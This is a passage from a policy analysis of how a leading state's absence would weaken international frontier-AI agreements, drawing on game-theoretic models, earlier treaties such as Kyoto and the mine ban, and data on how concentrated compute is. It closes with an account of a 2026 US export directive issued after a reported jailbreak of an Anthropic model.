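- **They fear losing business.** *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, along with the argument that researchers and investors would follow. The paper disputes much of this and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. But the fear can do damage even if it is mistaken. In the first example, half of a 40 percent cut leaked away at 25 percent coverage, leaving a net reduction of 5 percent. If worried governments had agreed on a cut of only 20 percent and nothing had leaked, the result would also have been 5 percent.
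- **Inspectors lose information.** To check trade in a controlled product, inspectors can compare the exporter's records with the importer's. If the exporting state stays out, they may have only the importer's. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a proposed American and Chinese pause in AI development in which both countries declare their computing power and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. A state outside such an agreement would owe the inspectors none of this.
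- **They have less to offer newcomers.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing AI resources and technology in order to attract states that are not at the forefront. Without the leading supplier, there is less to share. The costs of running the agreement also fall on fewer members, as Grabisch and colleagues point out.
- **The rule starts to look optional.** Columbia Magazine describes an experiment in which players could keep their chips or contribute them towards a threshold that nobody disclosed. If they missed it, nobody received the big prize. Most players were inclined to cooperate, but when a group saw one or two players contributing little, cooperation collapsed.

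The experiment is suggestive, but its players had at most about €40 at stake, and their situation was very different from that of governments. Governments can ask an absent state for its reasons, and they may decide that its refusal does not change their own duties. The effect is probably strongest among states that already had doubts. In the agreement of nine, a state that came to value each restraint at slightly less than 0.4 would lose its reason to stay.

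### Where the participation models mislead

Assuming that all states are equal simplifies the arithmetic, but it leads models to predict unusually small agreements. Grabisch and colleagues report that the early models, which made this assumption, typically gave agreements of two or three countries. One common version never allows more than four, however many countries there are. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) cites later work in which unequal costs and benefits can produce agreements with more members and larger gains.

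An agreement can gain members without achieving much more restraint. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large agreements are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. Those countries contribute little to the common good, so including them enlarges the agreement but does little to cut emissions.

The models also assume that every state knows the payoffs and agrees on them. In the example of nine small states, the agreement depends on the difference between 3.6 and 3.5. No government could estimate the benefits of a treaty that precisely. An error could make a worthless agreement look worth joining, or keep states out of a useful one. A leading state may also stay out because it honestly disagrees about the danger that the treaty addresses, which the models would wrongly classify as free riding.

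The simple game has no links to other issues either. Real states can pay reluctant states to join or exchange concessions on other issues, and they may value a reputation for keeping commitments. Economists have added these possibilities to the game to try to enlarge the stable agreement, along with trade penalties, which can make staying out more expensive.

The size of a stable agreement also depends on how far ahead states look. In the basic game, a state considering whether to leave assumes that no other member will follow. In a model by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, which Grabisch and colleagues discuss, the state also considers whether its departure would lead others to leave or join, and the stable agreement can then be of almost any size. Grabisch and colleagues also give their own example, in which the stable agreement is larger when countries must pay to leave. They justify the payment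 partly by the harm a departure does to the remaining members.

These objections cast much more doubt on the exact numbers than on the basic incentive. A state still has a reason to stay out if it can get most of the benefits without contributing, and the others lose the most when the absent state would have contributed the most.

### Recent models of AI agreements

Gan gives the most detailed of the recent models, a game between two countries considering a pause in frontier AI. One country, the leader, proposes a level of monitoring, and the other, the follower, accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, but either may still advance in secret. A country that catches the other in time can restart its own programme.

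In the baseline example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. Monitoring therefore has to catch about 32 percent of cheating attempts in time, because at that rate cheating is worth no more on average than complying. An agreement is possible only when adequate monitoring costs each country less than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

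Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, while one that cheats after two years needs 5.74 months. The necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its price extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts, since Gan says no evidence guides some of the national values behind them.

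Gan also estimates what a leader could achieve alone. The modelled probability of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both do. In the model, the follower's participation therefore adds little in the first year. It matters more afterwards, because a leader that paused alone for longer than a year would be overtaken, while a two-year mutual pause lowers the probability to 7 percent. These estimates assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the probability is 79 percent even after a two-year mutual pause. I would put little weight on the low figures without a good reason to believe that assumption.

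Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The choice depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four situations follow:

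- If both states consider a catastrophe costly enough, both pause.
- If both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.
- In the last case, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. With only two players, the closest equivalent to a leading supplier staying outside an agreement that others keep is the frontrunner racing while the laggard pauses. None of the four situations includes this case.

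*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model of two states or blocs, in which an agreement is more stable if the first to break it gains little advantage in the race and if keeping it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar incentives in words. It assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that willingness to join may depend heavily on that gap.

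The three formal models each have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and it is reasonable for studying a bargain between Washington and Beijing. But if one of two players refuses, no agreement remains, so these models can't show how one absence weakens an agreement among the others. Barrett's game can represent an agreement that continues without its most important member, but it leaves out secret progress and the race for an advantage. A model of what the remaining states could achieve on frontier AI would need to include both, with at least three players.

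## What happened when a leading supplier stayed out of earlier treaties?

Governments have several times gone ahead with an agreement that a major supplier would not or could not join. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms and the Mine Ban Convention. China sold armed drones from outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles and large drones. The damage to these agreements varied a great deal. In economists' models, Kyoto lost most of its expected effect on emissions without the United States. But some states that never joined the mine ban still stopped making or exporting mines.

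### Kyoto without its largest emitter

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialised countries only, which together had to bring six greenhouse gases 5.2 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, put the American share of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions at 36.1 percent and the Russian share at 17.4 percent. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in March 2001. Without the United States, according to *Bonn Voyage*, the Protocol would apply to only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

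Cost partly explains why the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. In *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, Böhringer and Vogt used a model of world trade and energy use to estimate that the original targets would cost each American $92 a year and each western European $23. Later concessions lowered the American figure to $49. The only survey they found of what voters would pay for climate protection came from Switzerland, where the average answer was about $17. Swiss answers are weak evidence of American opinion, but even $49 is nearly three times that amount. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had also resolved unanimously not to accept a treaty without commitments from developing countries.

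The American exit gave Russia a veto. The Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, 63.9 percent remained, so any state or group with more than 8.9 percent could block the treaty. Russia could do so alone, as could Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand together.

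These countries used their position to win two concessions from the European Union in 2001, at conferences in Bonn and Marrakech. One allowed generous credit for "sinks", the forests and farmland that absorb carbon. The other removed the limits the EU had wanted on trade in emission permits. At Marrakech, Russia pressed further demands, some jointly with other countries in its negotiating group. Almost all parties insisted that the Bonn deal was settled, but Russia reopened it and raised its annual credit for managing forests from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon. Russia ratified the Protocol in 2004, and it took effect the following February.

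Böhringer and Vogt modelled the US exit from the Kyoto Protocol separately from the concessions. They compared global emissions in 2010 with a projection without the Protocol.

| United States | Rules | Change in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| In | Original targets, no permit trading | −9.6% |
| Out | Original targets, no permit trading | −2.8% |
| Out | Extra sink credits, no permit trading | −2.3% |
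| In | Extra sink credits and permit trading | −4.4% |
| Out | Extra sink credits and permit trading | −0.7% |

Under the original targets, the exit alone removed 6.8 of the 9.6 percentage points. It would also have made those targets more expensive for some of the countries that stayed, because fuel prices would have fallen less without American cuts. The annual cost per person would have risen from $23 to $31 in western Europe and from $53 to $67 in Japan.

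The American absence may explain only part of the fall from 9.6 to 0.7 percent, though Böhringer and Vogt come close to blaming it for the whole fall. Löschel and Zhang describe how the United States pressed for generous sink credits and unrestricted trading before it left, so the final rules might have been much the same had it stayed. The fairer comparison is therefore between 4.4 and 0.7 percent, which is still a loss of more than four-fifths.

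So little remained because of a surplus in the permit market. Emissions in Russia, Ukraine and eastern Europe had collapsed along with their economies after 1990, so their targets gave them far more permits than they needed. Negotiators called this surplus "hot air" because selling it let a buyer emit more without anybody else emitting less. Löschel and Zhang projected that in 2010 the surplus would be 352 million tonnes of carbon, while the other remaining countries would need 298 million tonnes of reductions. The United States would have needed another 514 million. Without US demand, the surplus was more than enough to cover the required reductions, so in a competitive market the permit price would fall to zero and no country would have to cut emissions. Böhringer (2002), in *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn*, likewise found that the US withdrawal and the Bonn concessions would leave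 emissions at business-as-usual levels.

The remaining 0.7 percent in Böhringer and Vogt's final scenario depends on their assumption that the former Soviet Union acts as a monopolist and holds back permits to keep the price up. Unsold permits cannot justify extra emissions, so this market power would have made the treaty slightly better for the climate. Böhringer and Löschel (2001) found the same effect in *Market Power in International Emission Trading*.

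In *Economic consequences of the US withdrawal from the Kyoto/Bonn Protocol*, Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo (2002) predicted a smaller fall in the permit price than most other studies did. In their model, cheap permits weaken the incentive to invest in energy-saving research. Emissions then rise, which increases demand for permits and pushes the price partly back up. *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto-Marrakesh Versus the McKibbin-Wilcoxen Blueprint* cites model estimates of the fall ranging from 14 to 85 percent for the American exit and the extra sink credits combined.

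All these figures are projections made in 2001 and 2002. The models of Böhringer and Vogt and of Löschel and Zhang cover only carbon dioxide and assume that countries meet their targets. Böhringer and Vogt reran theirs 1,000 times with different assumptions about how strongly trade and energy use respond to prices, and the cut in the final scenario was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent in nine runs out of ten. But every run used the same forecast of emissions without a treaty, in which American emissions rose by about a third between 1990 and 2010. Actual American emissions ended up well below that after a recession and a shift from coal to gas, so the models probably overstated how much the American target would have achieved.

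The problem with entry-into-force thresholds would carry over to AI most directly. If a treaty on frontier AI could start only when its members held a fixed share of the world's compute, the absence of one large holder would let the next largest set terms. Negotiators can avoid this by requiring a set number of ratifications instead, as the Council of Europe's AI treaty does. The collapse in emission cuts is relevant only to AI agreements that limit a world total, such as a cap on training compute. A rule that companies must test models before selling them in participating states would not fail in the same way.

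### Genetically modified crops and the power of importers

The Cartagena Protocol, in force since September 2003, regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country, which can then assess the risk and refuse the shipment. American farmers grew more than half of the world's genetically modified crops when the Protocol took effect. The United States has not joined, and cannot unless it first ratifies the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity.

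The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* allows parties to trade with non-parties, but Article 24 requires movements of organisms between them to be "consistent with the objective of this Protocol". Parties may make separate agreements with non-parties and must encourage them to join and to share information. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is much stricter, because its general rule forbids parties to trade waste with non-parties.

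Article 24 of the Protocol puts no duty on states that have not joined, as NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, notes. But an importing state can write the Protocol's procedure into its own law and apply it to every seed shipment, wherever it comes from. An exporter that ignores the procedure may then lose the sale.

Trade law also affects what an importer may demand, and here the United States' absence did matter. In 2003 it joined Canada and Argentina in challenging European restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). European regulators had in effect stopped approving new genetically modified products, and several member states had banned products that the EU had already approved. The EU defended itself by citing the Protocol, including the provisions that give importers 270 days to decide, allow them more time if they need more information, and let them change a decision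 in light of new science.

The WTO panel declined to take the Protocol into account. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must consider other rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties". The panel understood "the parties" to mean all WTO members, not just those in the dispute. It concluded that the Protocol "is not in force for Argentina, Canada or the United States", according to a report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of campaign groups. The panel doubted that a state would agree to a rule under which treaties it had refused could change the meaning of one it had accepted.

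On this reading, American membership alone would have made no difference. Canada and Argentina had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and many other WTO members were also outside it. The panel left open what it would have done if all the states in the dispute had been parties. The commentary *WTO and MEAs* (2007) suggests that the panel was glad to avoid the question. Critics pointed out that the ruling would exclude almost any environmental treaty, since few include every WTO member. The panel did accept that it could consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, for evidence of a word's ordinary meaning.

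The EU lost on several points. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that each type of European measure broke WTO rules in at least some respect. The general freeze on approvals caused undue delay. The national bans failed because no adequate risk assessment supported them, according to the official summary reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The Protocol probably would not have justified either the freeze or the bans. Under it, importing countries have time to decide and may take precautions, but they are also expected to base decisions on a risk assessment, and an open-ended freeze on all products is hard to reconcile with case-by-case decisions.

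Importers kept their most important power, the right to require approval before a product goes on sale. The three complaining states did not challenge the EU's right to do this, so the panel did not examine it, as the Oakland Institute, an American advocacy group, noted when the preliminary ruling came out. A country could still assess each product and refuse any that the assessment showed to be too risky, provided it decided without undue delay. The EU later also required labelling and traceability. There is no estimate of how the American absence affected biodiversity or trade comparable to the models of Kyoto, so the case for calling the loss modest rests on the powers importers kept.

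This precedent is more encouraging than Kyoto for states that import AI. A country can require tests before a model goes on sale without any treaty obligation on the supplier's government, just as it can screen imported seed. An AI treaty might not protect that requirement in a trade dispute with a state that had refused the treaty, although the trade rules at issue in the biotech case concerned food safety and animal and plant health and might not apply to AI services at all. The comparison is weakest for harms that begin before import. A seed does most of its ecological damage where someone plants it, but a developer can lose control of a model, or have its weights stolen, in a country where importers have no say.

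### Drones from outside the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987 and is not a treaty. Its members agree on guidelines and apply them through their own export laws. The strictest guidelines cover Category I systems, which DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020) describes as able to travel more than 300 km and carry more than 500 kg. Members are supposed to refuse to export them except in rare cases. The drafters had missiles in mind, but the definition also covers large drones such as the American Reaper.

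China is not a member. It applied in 2004, but the existing members doubted its export controls and did not admit it. China was not yet a leading supplier of armed drones. It became one later, while the United States, the most advanced producer, was limiting its exports.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses data from 1994 to 2019 to examine why some countries sought and acquired armed drones and others did not. Security threats such as terrorism helped predict which countries did, and so did the type of government. Non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones from 2011 to 2019, but there was no significant difference before 2011. The paper attributes this change to China's entry into the export market.

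*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to one country in the same period. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 220 drones that China had delivered to 16 countries in a decade, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. By 2025 China was exporting to about 18 countries, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), which names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as the main customers. Of those four, only Pakistan buys large amounts of other Chinese weapons, so drones brought China into markets where it had sold little.

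Some of the 11 countries could have acquired armed drones even if China had joined the regime, either by buying from Israel, which was also outside it, or by developing their own, as several of the other seven did. According to Horowitz and colleagues, China says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits. If that is right, membership would have required China to consider each sale carefully but would not have created a presumption against it. In that case, where the threshold was set may have mattered as much as China's absence.

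American restraint helped China find customers. *Kill Empowerment*, published by E-International Relations, argues that the regime helped China enter the market, and *Proliferated Drones*, from the Washington research institute CNAS, concludes that limits on American exports did not significantly slow the spread of drones. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) explains that the United States could enforce conditions on how buyers used its drones by cutting off spare parts and ammunition, while China attached no conditions. Some buyers of Chinese drones might otherwise have bought American ones and been bound by those conditions.

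The United States gradually loosened its rules. A 2015 policy was meant to make exports easier. The first Trump administration went further in 2018 by letting companies sell armed drones directly to foreign governments and by reclassifying drones that carry only laser target designators as unarmed, as Horowitz and Schwartz described at the time. In 2020 it decided to treat slower drones as if they fell outside Category I, and in September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones as it reviews those of crewed aircraft. One of the main arguments for these changes was competition from China, whose sales as an outsider had made restraint look pointless to the United States, the member that had given up the most business.

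The drone case suggests that for AI, too, it matters who could replace a supplier that holds back. The replacement is not always the supplier with the largest market share. If American companies accepted limits on whom they could sell to, a Chinese developer with a slightly weaker model might take many of their customers, especially if the limits applied only to models above some capability threshold. Customers could switch faster if the replacement model were open-weight. A drone buyer still needs deliveries, training and spare parts, which the supplier can withhold, but someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, though they still need chips to run it.

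### A ban that outsiders partly followed

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. By 2025 more than 160 states had joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan had not. States outside the convention held most of the remaining stockpiled mines. Nobody has a good figure for these five countries' share of production before the ban, but all of them had made mines on a large scale.

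Even so, non-parties changed their behavior, most clearly in trade. Open exports of antipersonnel mines between governments had nearly stopped by the late 1990s, and several non-parties adopted moratoria or limits on exports. Production also shrank. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines, but in recent years campaigners who track compliance have listed only about a dozen that still did so or reserved the right to. The United States has made none since 1997 and, apart from a reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, used none in war after 1991.

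Some other states outside the convention kept using mines. Myanmar's army has laid them throughout the years the convention has been in force, and Russia has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. States that stayed out have generally been more willing to stop selling mines than to give up the option of using them in a war they considered important.

The convention did not cause all of the restraint. Congress banned American exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before negotiators finished the text. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan also accepted a weaker 1996 protocol, which restricts mines without prohibiting them and bars transfers of those that are hard to detect. Mines were cheap, so exporters gave up little money, and rich armies had other ways to slow an enemy. The humanitarian campaign that produced the convention also influenced public opinion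 directly in countries that never joined, so its effect is almost impossible to separate from the convention's.

American policy on antipersonnel mines shows how fragile restraint can be when no treaty requires it. In 2020 the first Trump administration lifted a rule that had confined use of the mines to the Korean peninsula, and in 2022 President Joe Biden restored it. But in November 2024 he agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the convention. In December 2025 American newspapers reported a memo in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cancelled the 2022 limits.

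Some participants also began to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five said they needed every available means of defence against Russia. Ukraine had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension. Under the convention, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends.

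These departures fit the logic of mutual restraint. Russia had been outside the treaty for more than 25 years, and its neighbours had accepted that. Some left when it became more likely that they would have to fight Russia. Brazil and South Africa had no comparable reason to leave. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so a shared border did not by itself determine whether a state left.

Outsiders complied most where they had little to lose by it, so the mine ban is a poor guide to frontier AI. The most capable models could bring large profits and military advantages, and there is not yet an equivalent of the photographs of injured civilians that made mines shameful. The withdrawals from the ban are more relevant. If states agreed not to use AI for some military purpose and a rival stayed outside, the agreement might hold for years before the members with the most to fear from that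 rival quickly withdrew.

### What separates large losses from small ones

| Agreement | The outsider's position | Main damage | Best evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | United States: 36.1% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | Loss of the largest cut, weaker rules and a permit surplus | Projections from economic models |
| Cartagena Protocol | United States: more than half of genetically modified crops in 2003 | Importers could not rely on the Protocol in a trade dispute | One legal ruling |
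| Missile Technology Control Regime | China: sold to 11 of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones in 2011–2019 | Buyers found another source, and the United States relaxed its rules | Statistical study and sales counts |
| Mine Ban Convention | United States, Russia, China and others: most of the remaining stocks | Small at first, then withdrawals by states that feared Russia | Records of production, trade and use, with many possible causes |

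A state's market share is a poor guide to how much its absence weakens a treaty. The United States had a larger share of genetically modified crops than of industrialised countries' emissions, yet its absence appears to have weakened the Cartagena Protocol much less than the Kyoto Protocol. The difference is that an importing country can stop seeds at its border but cannot keep out American carbon dioxide.

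The drone case turned out worse than the mine case because the outsider could profit from others' restraint. When an American company did not sell an armed drone, China could make the sale instead and gain political influence over the buyer. Hardly anyone wanted the business that mine exporters gave up. This difference probably matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding, since neither the Mine Ban Convention, which is a treaty, nor the missile regime, which is not, bound the outsider.

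Negotiators caused some of the damage. The 55 percent rule gave Russia its veto, and the Category I threshold allowed for a capable drone just below it. Both choices would have done less harm if every major supplier had joined. A group that expects a leading state to stay out can at least avoid rules that work only if that state joins.

The four cases can suggest these explanations but not test them, because they differ in subject, decade and kind of agreement all at once, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one feature. The United States is the outsider in two cases and one of several large outsiders in a third, and its Senate is unusually reluctant to approve treaties. Some of what looks like the effect of a missing supplier may therefore be due to American politics.

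The selection also covers only agreements that survived long enough to study, so it leaves out failures, such as talks that collapsed because a leading state would not take part. It leaves out successes as well, because a reluctant supplier that later joined does not count as an absentee. Unlike the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of the four agreements used trade restrictions to push outsiders to join, so they are not evidence of what Kyoto or the missile regime would have achieved with that kind of pressure.

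## Do few developers and concentrated compute make the absence more or less damaging?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share is about twice the share of industrialised countries' emissions that the Kyoto Protocol lost when the United States stayed out. Other countries therefore lose a great deal when the United States stays out of an AI agreement, but they could recover most of it if that one government decided to join.

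### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides an older baseline, with data on about 500 large systems. As of May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the computing performance in such data in the United States and 15 percent in China. Pilz and colleagues, who collected the data for the paper, estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. The newer estimate uses customs and production records instead of a list of known systems, so the difference between 15 and 10 percent does not show that China's share fell.

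Ownership of AI compute is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate a Chinese share of about 11 percent, measured by the electrical power the chips need. But owners often rent out their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models.

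Chinese developers also use chips outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24 percent of China's compute by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of those data centres are in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had also brought China chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of the country's compute.

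When a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, Malaysia has authority over the data centre, China over the company, and the United States over the export of the chips. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its control by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they have reason to know that the receiving data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to fewer than 1,000 H100 chips, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards it.

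The most capable models come from an even smaller group of countries than the chips do. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world 13, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, the two countries account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

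But other developers are not far behind them. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about four months. An average lag can hide a larger gap in a particular skill. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that American and British evaluators found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 whose weights soon became public, was significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than the newest American frontier models.

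### How much compute an agreement would cover

Suppose a treaty covers all AI compute on its parties' territory, and every state joins except those in the first column. The last column assumes a 40 percent cut with full compliance and no leakage, which is the most favourable version of the net-reduction formula.

| Absent | Coverage | Fall in the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 40% |
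| China | 90% | 36% |
| United States | 28% | 11% |
| United States and China | 18% | 7% |

These figures depend on whether the treaty applies by territory or by company. If Chinese companies get 24 percent of their compute abroad, the 10 percent of the world's compute inside China makes up the other 76 percent of their supply, and their total is about 13 percent of the world's. If China stayed outside, a treaty based on territory could still cover the 3 percent abroad, provided the host countries had joined. A treaty that regulated companies by home country would miss it, and coverage would fall from 90 to 87 percent. The 13 percent is rough because it combines estimates from two organisations, and customs records may miss smuggled chips.

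If the United States stayed out, a treaty based on who owns compute would lose more coverage than one based on where the compute is located. The five American companies own 71 percent of compute, including what they hold in data centres abroad, and other American owners would add to that share. The treaty would therefore cover less than 29 percent, even if every other owner's home state joined.

Total compute is also a poor measure of frontier training. If both powers stayed out, a cap on training would cover 18 percent of the world's chips but almost none of the training runs that worry governments most. According to Epoch AI, the top frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Chips now used for other purposes could therefore be moved to training, and by far the largest stock of these chips is in the United States.

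### What each absence costs, obligation by obligation

| Obligation | United States absent | China absent | Both absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or pause on training | Most compute and the leading developers escape it | It reaches most compute, but Chinese developers can catch up | It reaches almost no frontier training |
| Testing before release | Developers of the strongest models test only if they choose to or their own government insists | Chinese open-weight models may reach users before any outside test | Participants can require tests only of weaker models made at home |
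| Limits on transferring dangerous models | Washington alone decides who gets the strongest models | Buyers can turn to a slightly weaker Chinese model | Participants have almost nothing to withhold |
| Incident reporting | Participants lose reports from most leading developers | Participants lose reports from inside China | Participants rely on victims, users and voluntary disclosure |

An American absence does the most damage to an agreement that caps or pauses training. China would have little reason to accept a limit that its main rival had refused, so the agreement's coverage could soon fall from 28 percent to 18 percent. American developers would also have plenty of spare compute to expand with while others held back.

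If China alone stayed out, it would struggle to replace the training that others gave up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, a figure that could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The greater danger is that Chinese developers would keep improving their models while American models stood still. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about six and a half months. A pause much longer than that might give China the lead, and American officials who expected this would probably refuse to pause. Catching up might take China longer than six and a half months, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and a pause would deprive them of newer ones.

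A leading state's absence can do less damage to testing before release, because one developer's tests are useful even if another developer does none. Testing can also happen without a treaty. Before launching its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the American developer Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups, which spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. If the United States stays outside an agreement, the British institute can still do this work, but it has no right to insist on testing the next model, and no treaty gives it a say over whether a model is released.

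A Chinese absence causes a different problem for testing, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Anyone can examine those models after publication, as American and British evaluators did with Kimi K3. Evaluators can then warn users and help governments prepare, but it is too late to delay the release.

Limits on transferring dangerous models have the same weakness as limits on armed drones, so China's absence does more harm here than its 10 percent share of compute suggests. If a published Chinese model reaches the restricted level four months later, the limit delays access by four months. That might be enough time to repair many software vulnerabilities before attackers get the same tools, but it would do little against a danger with no quick remedy.

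The United States may impose limits of this kind without joining an agreement, as it did in June 2026. The member states would then get some of the protection but have no say over who receives a model and when.

Incident reporting would suffer least from either state's absence, because each report is useful by itself and victims can report what happened to them. Most of the leading developers are American, so an American absence would still remove much of the information about failures inside laboratories. The Indian Express calls for India to seek a place in any reporting framework because harms that begin elsewhere will reach Indian markets. Washington and Beijing could warn each other through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, even if both stayed out of a wider agreement, but India would receive no warnings through it.

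### The case that concentration makes absence worse

Importers of oil or grain who distrust one supplier can often buy from another. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the judgment that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own. A participating middle power whose customers lose access to American models therefore has no equally good domestic supplier to offer them. The best replacement may be Chinese, which would leave those customers dependent on another state outside the agreement.

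The absent state can also cut customers off, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos can exploit software weaknesses unusually quickly, so Anthropic had limited it to selected partners. Fable is a version for the public with extra safeguards. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) notes that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries lost access to Mythos less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it would be extended to them.

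On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included. It probably had no quick way to establish who was a foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

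The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen identified only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based in law.

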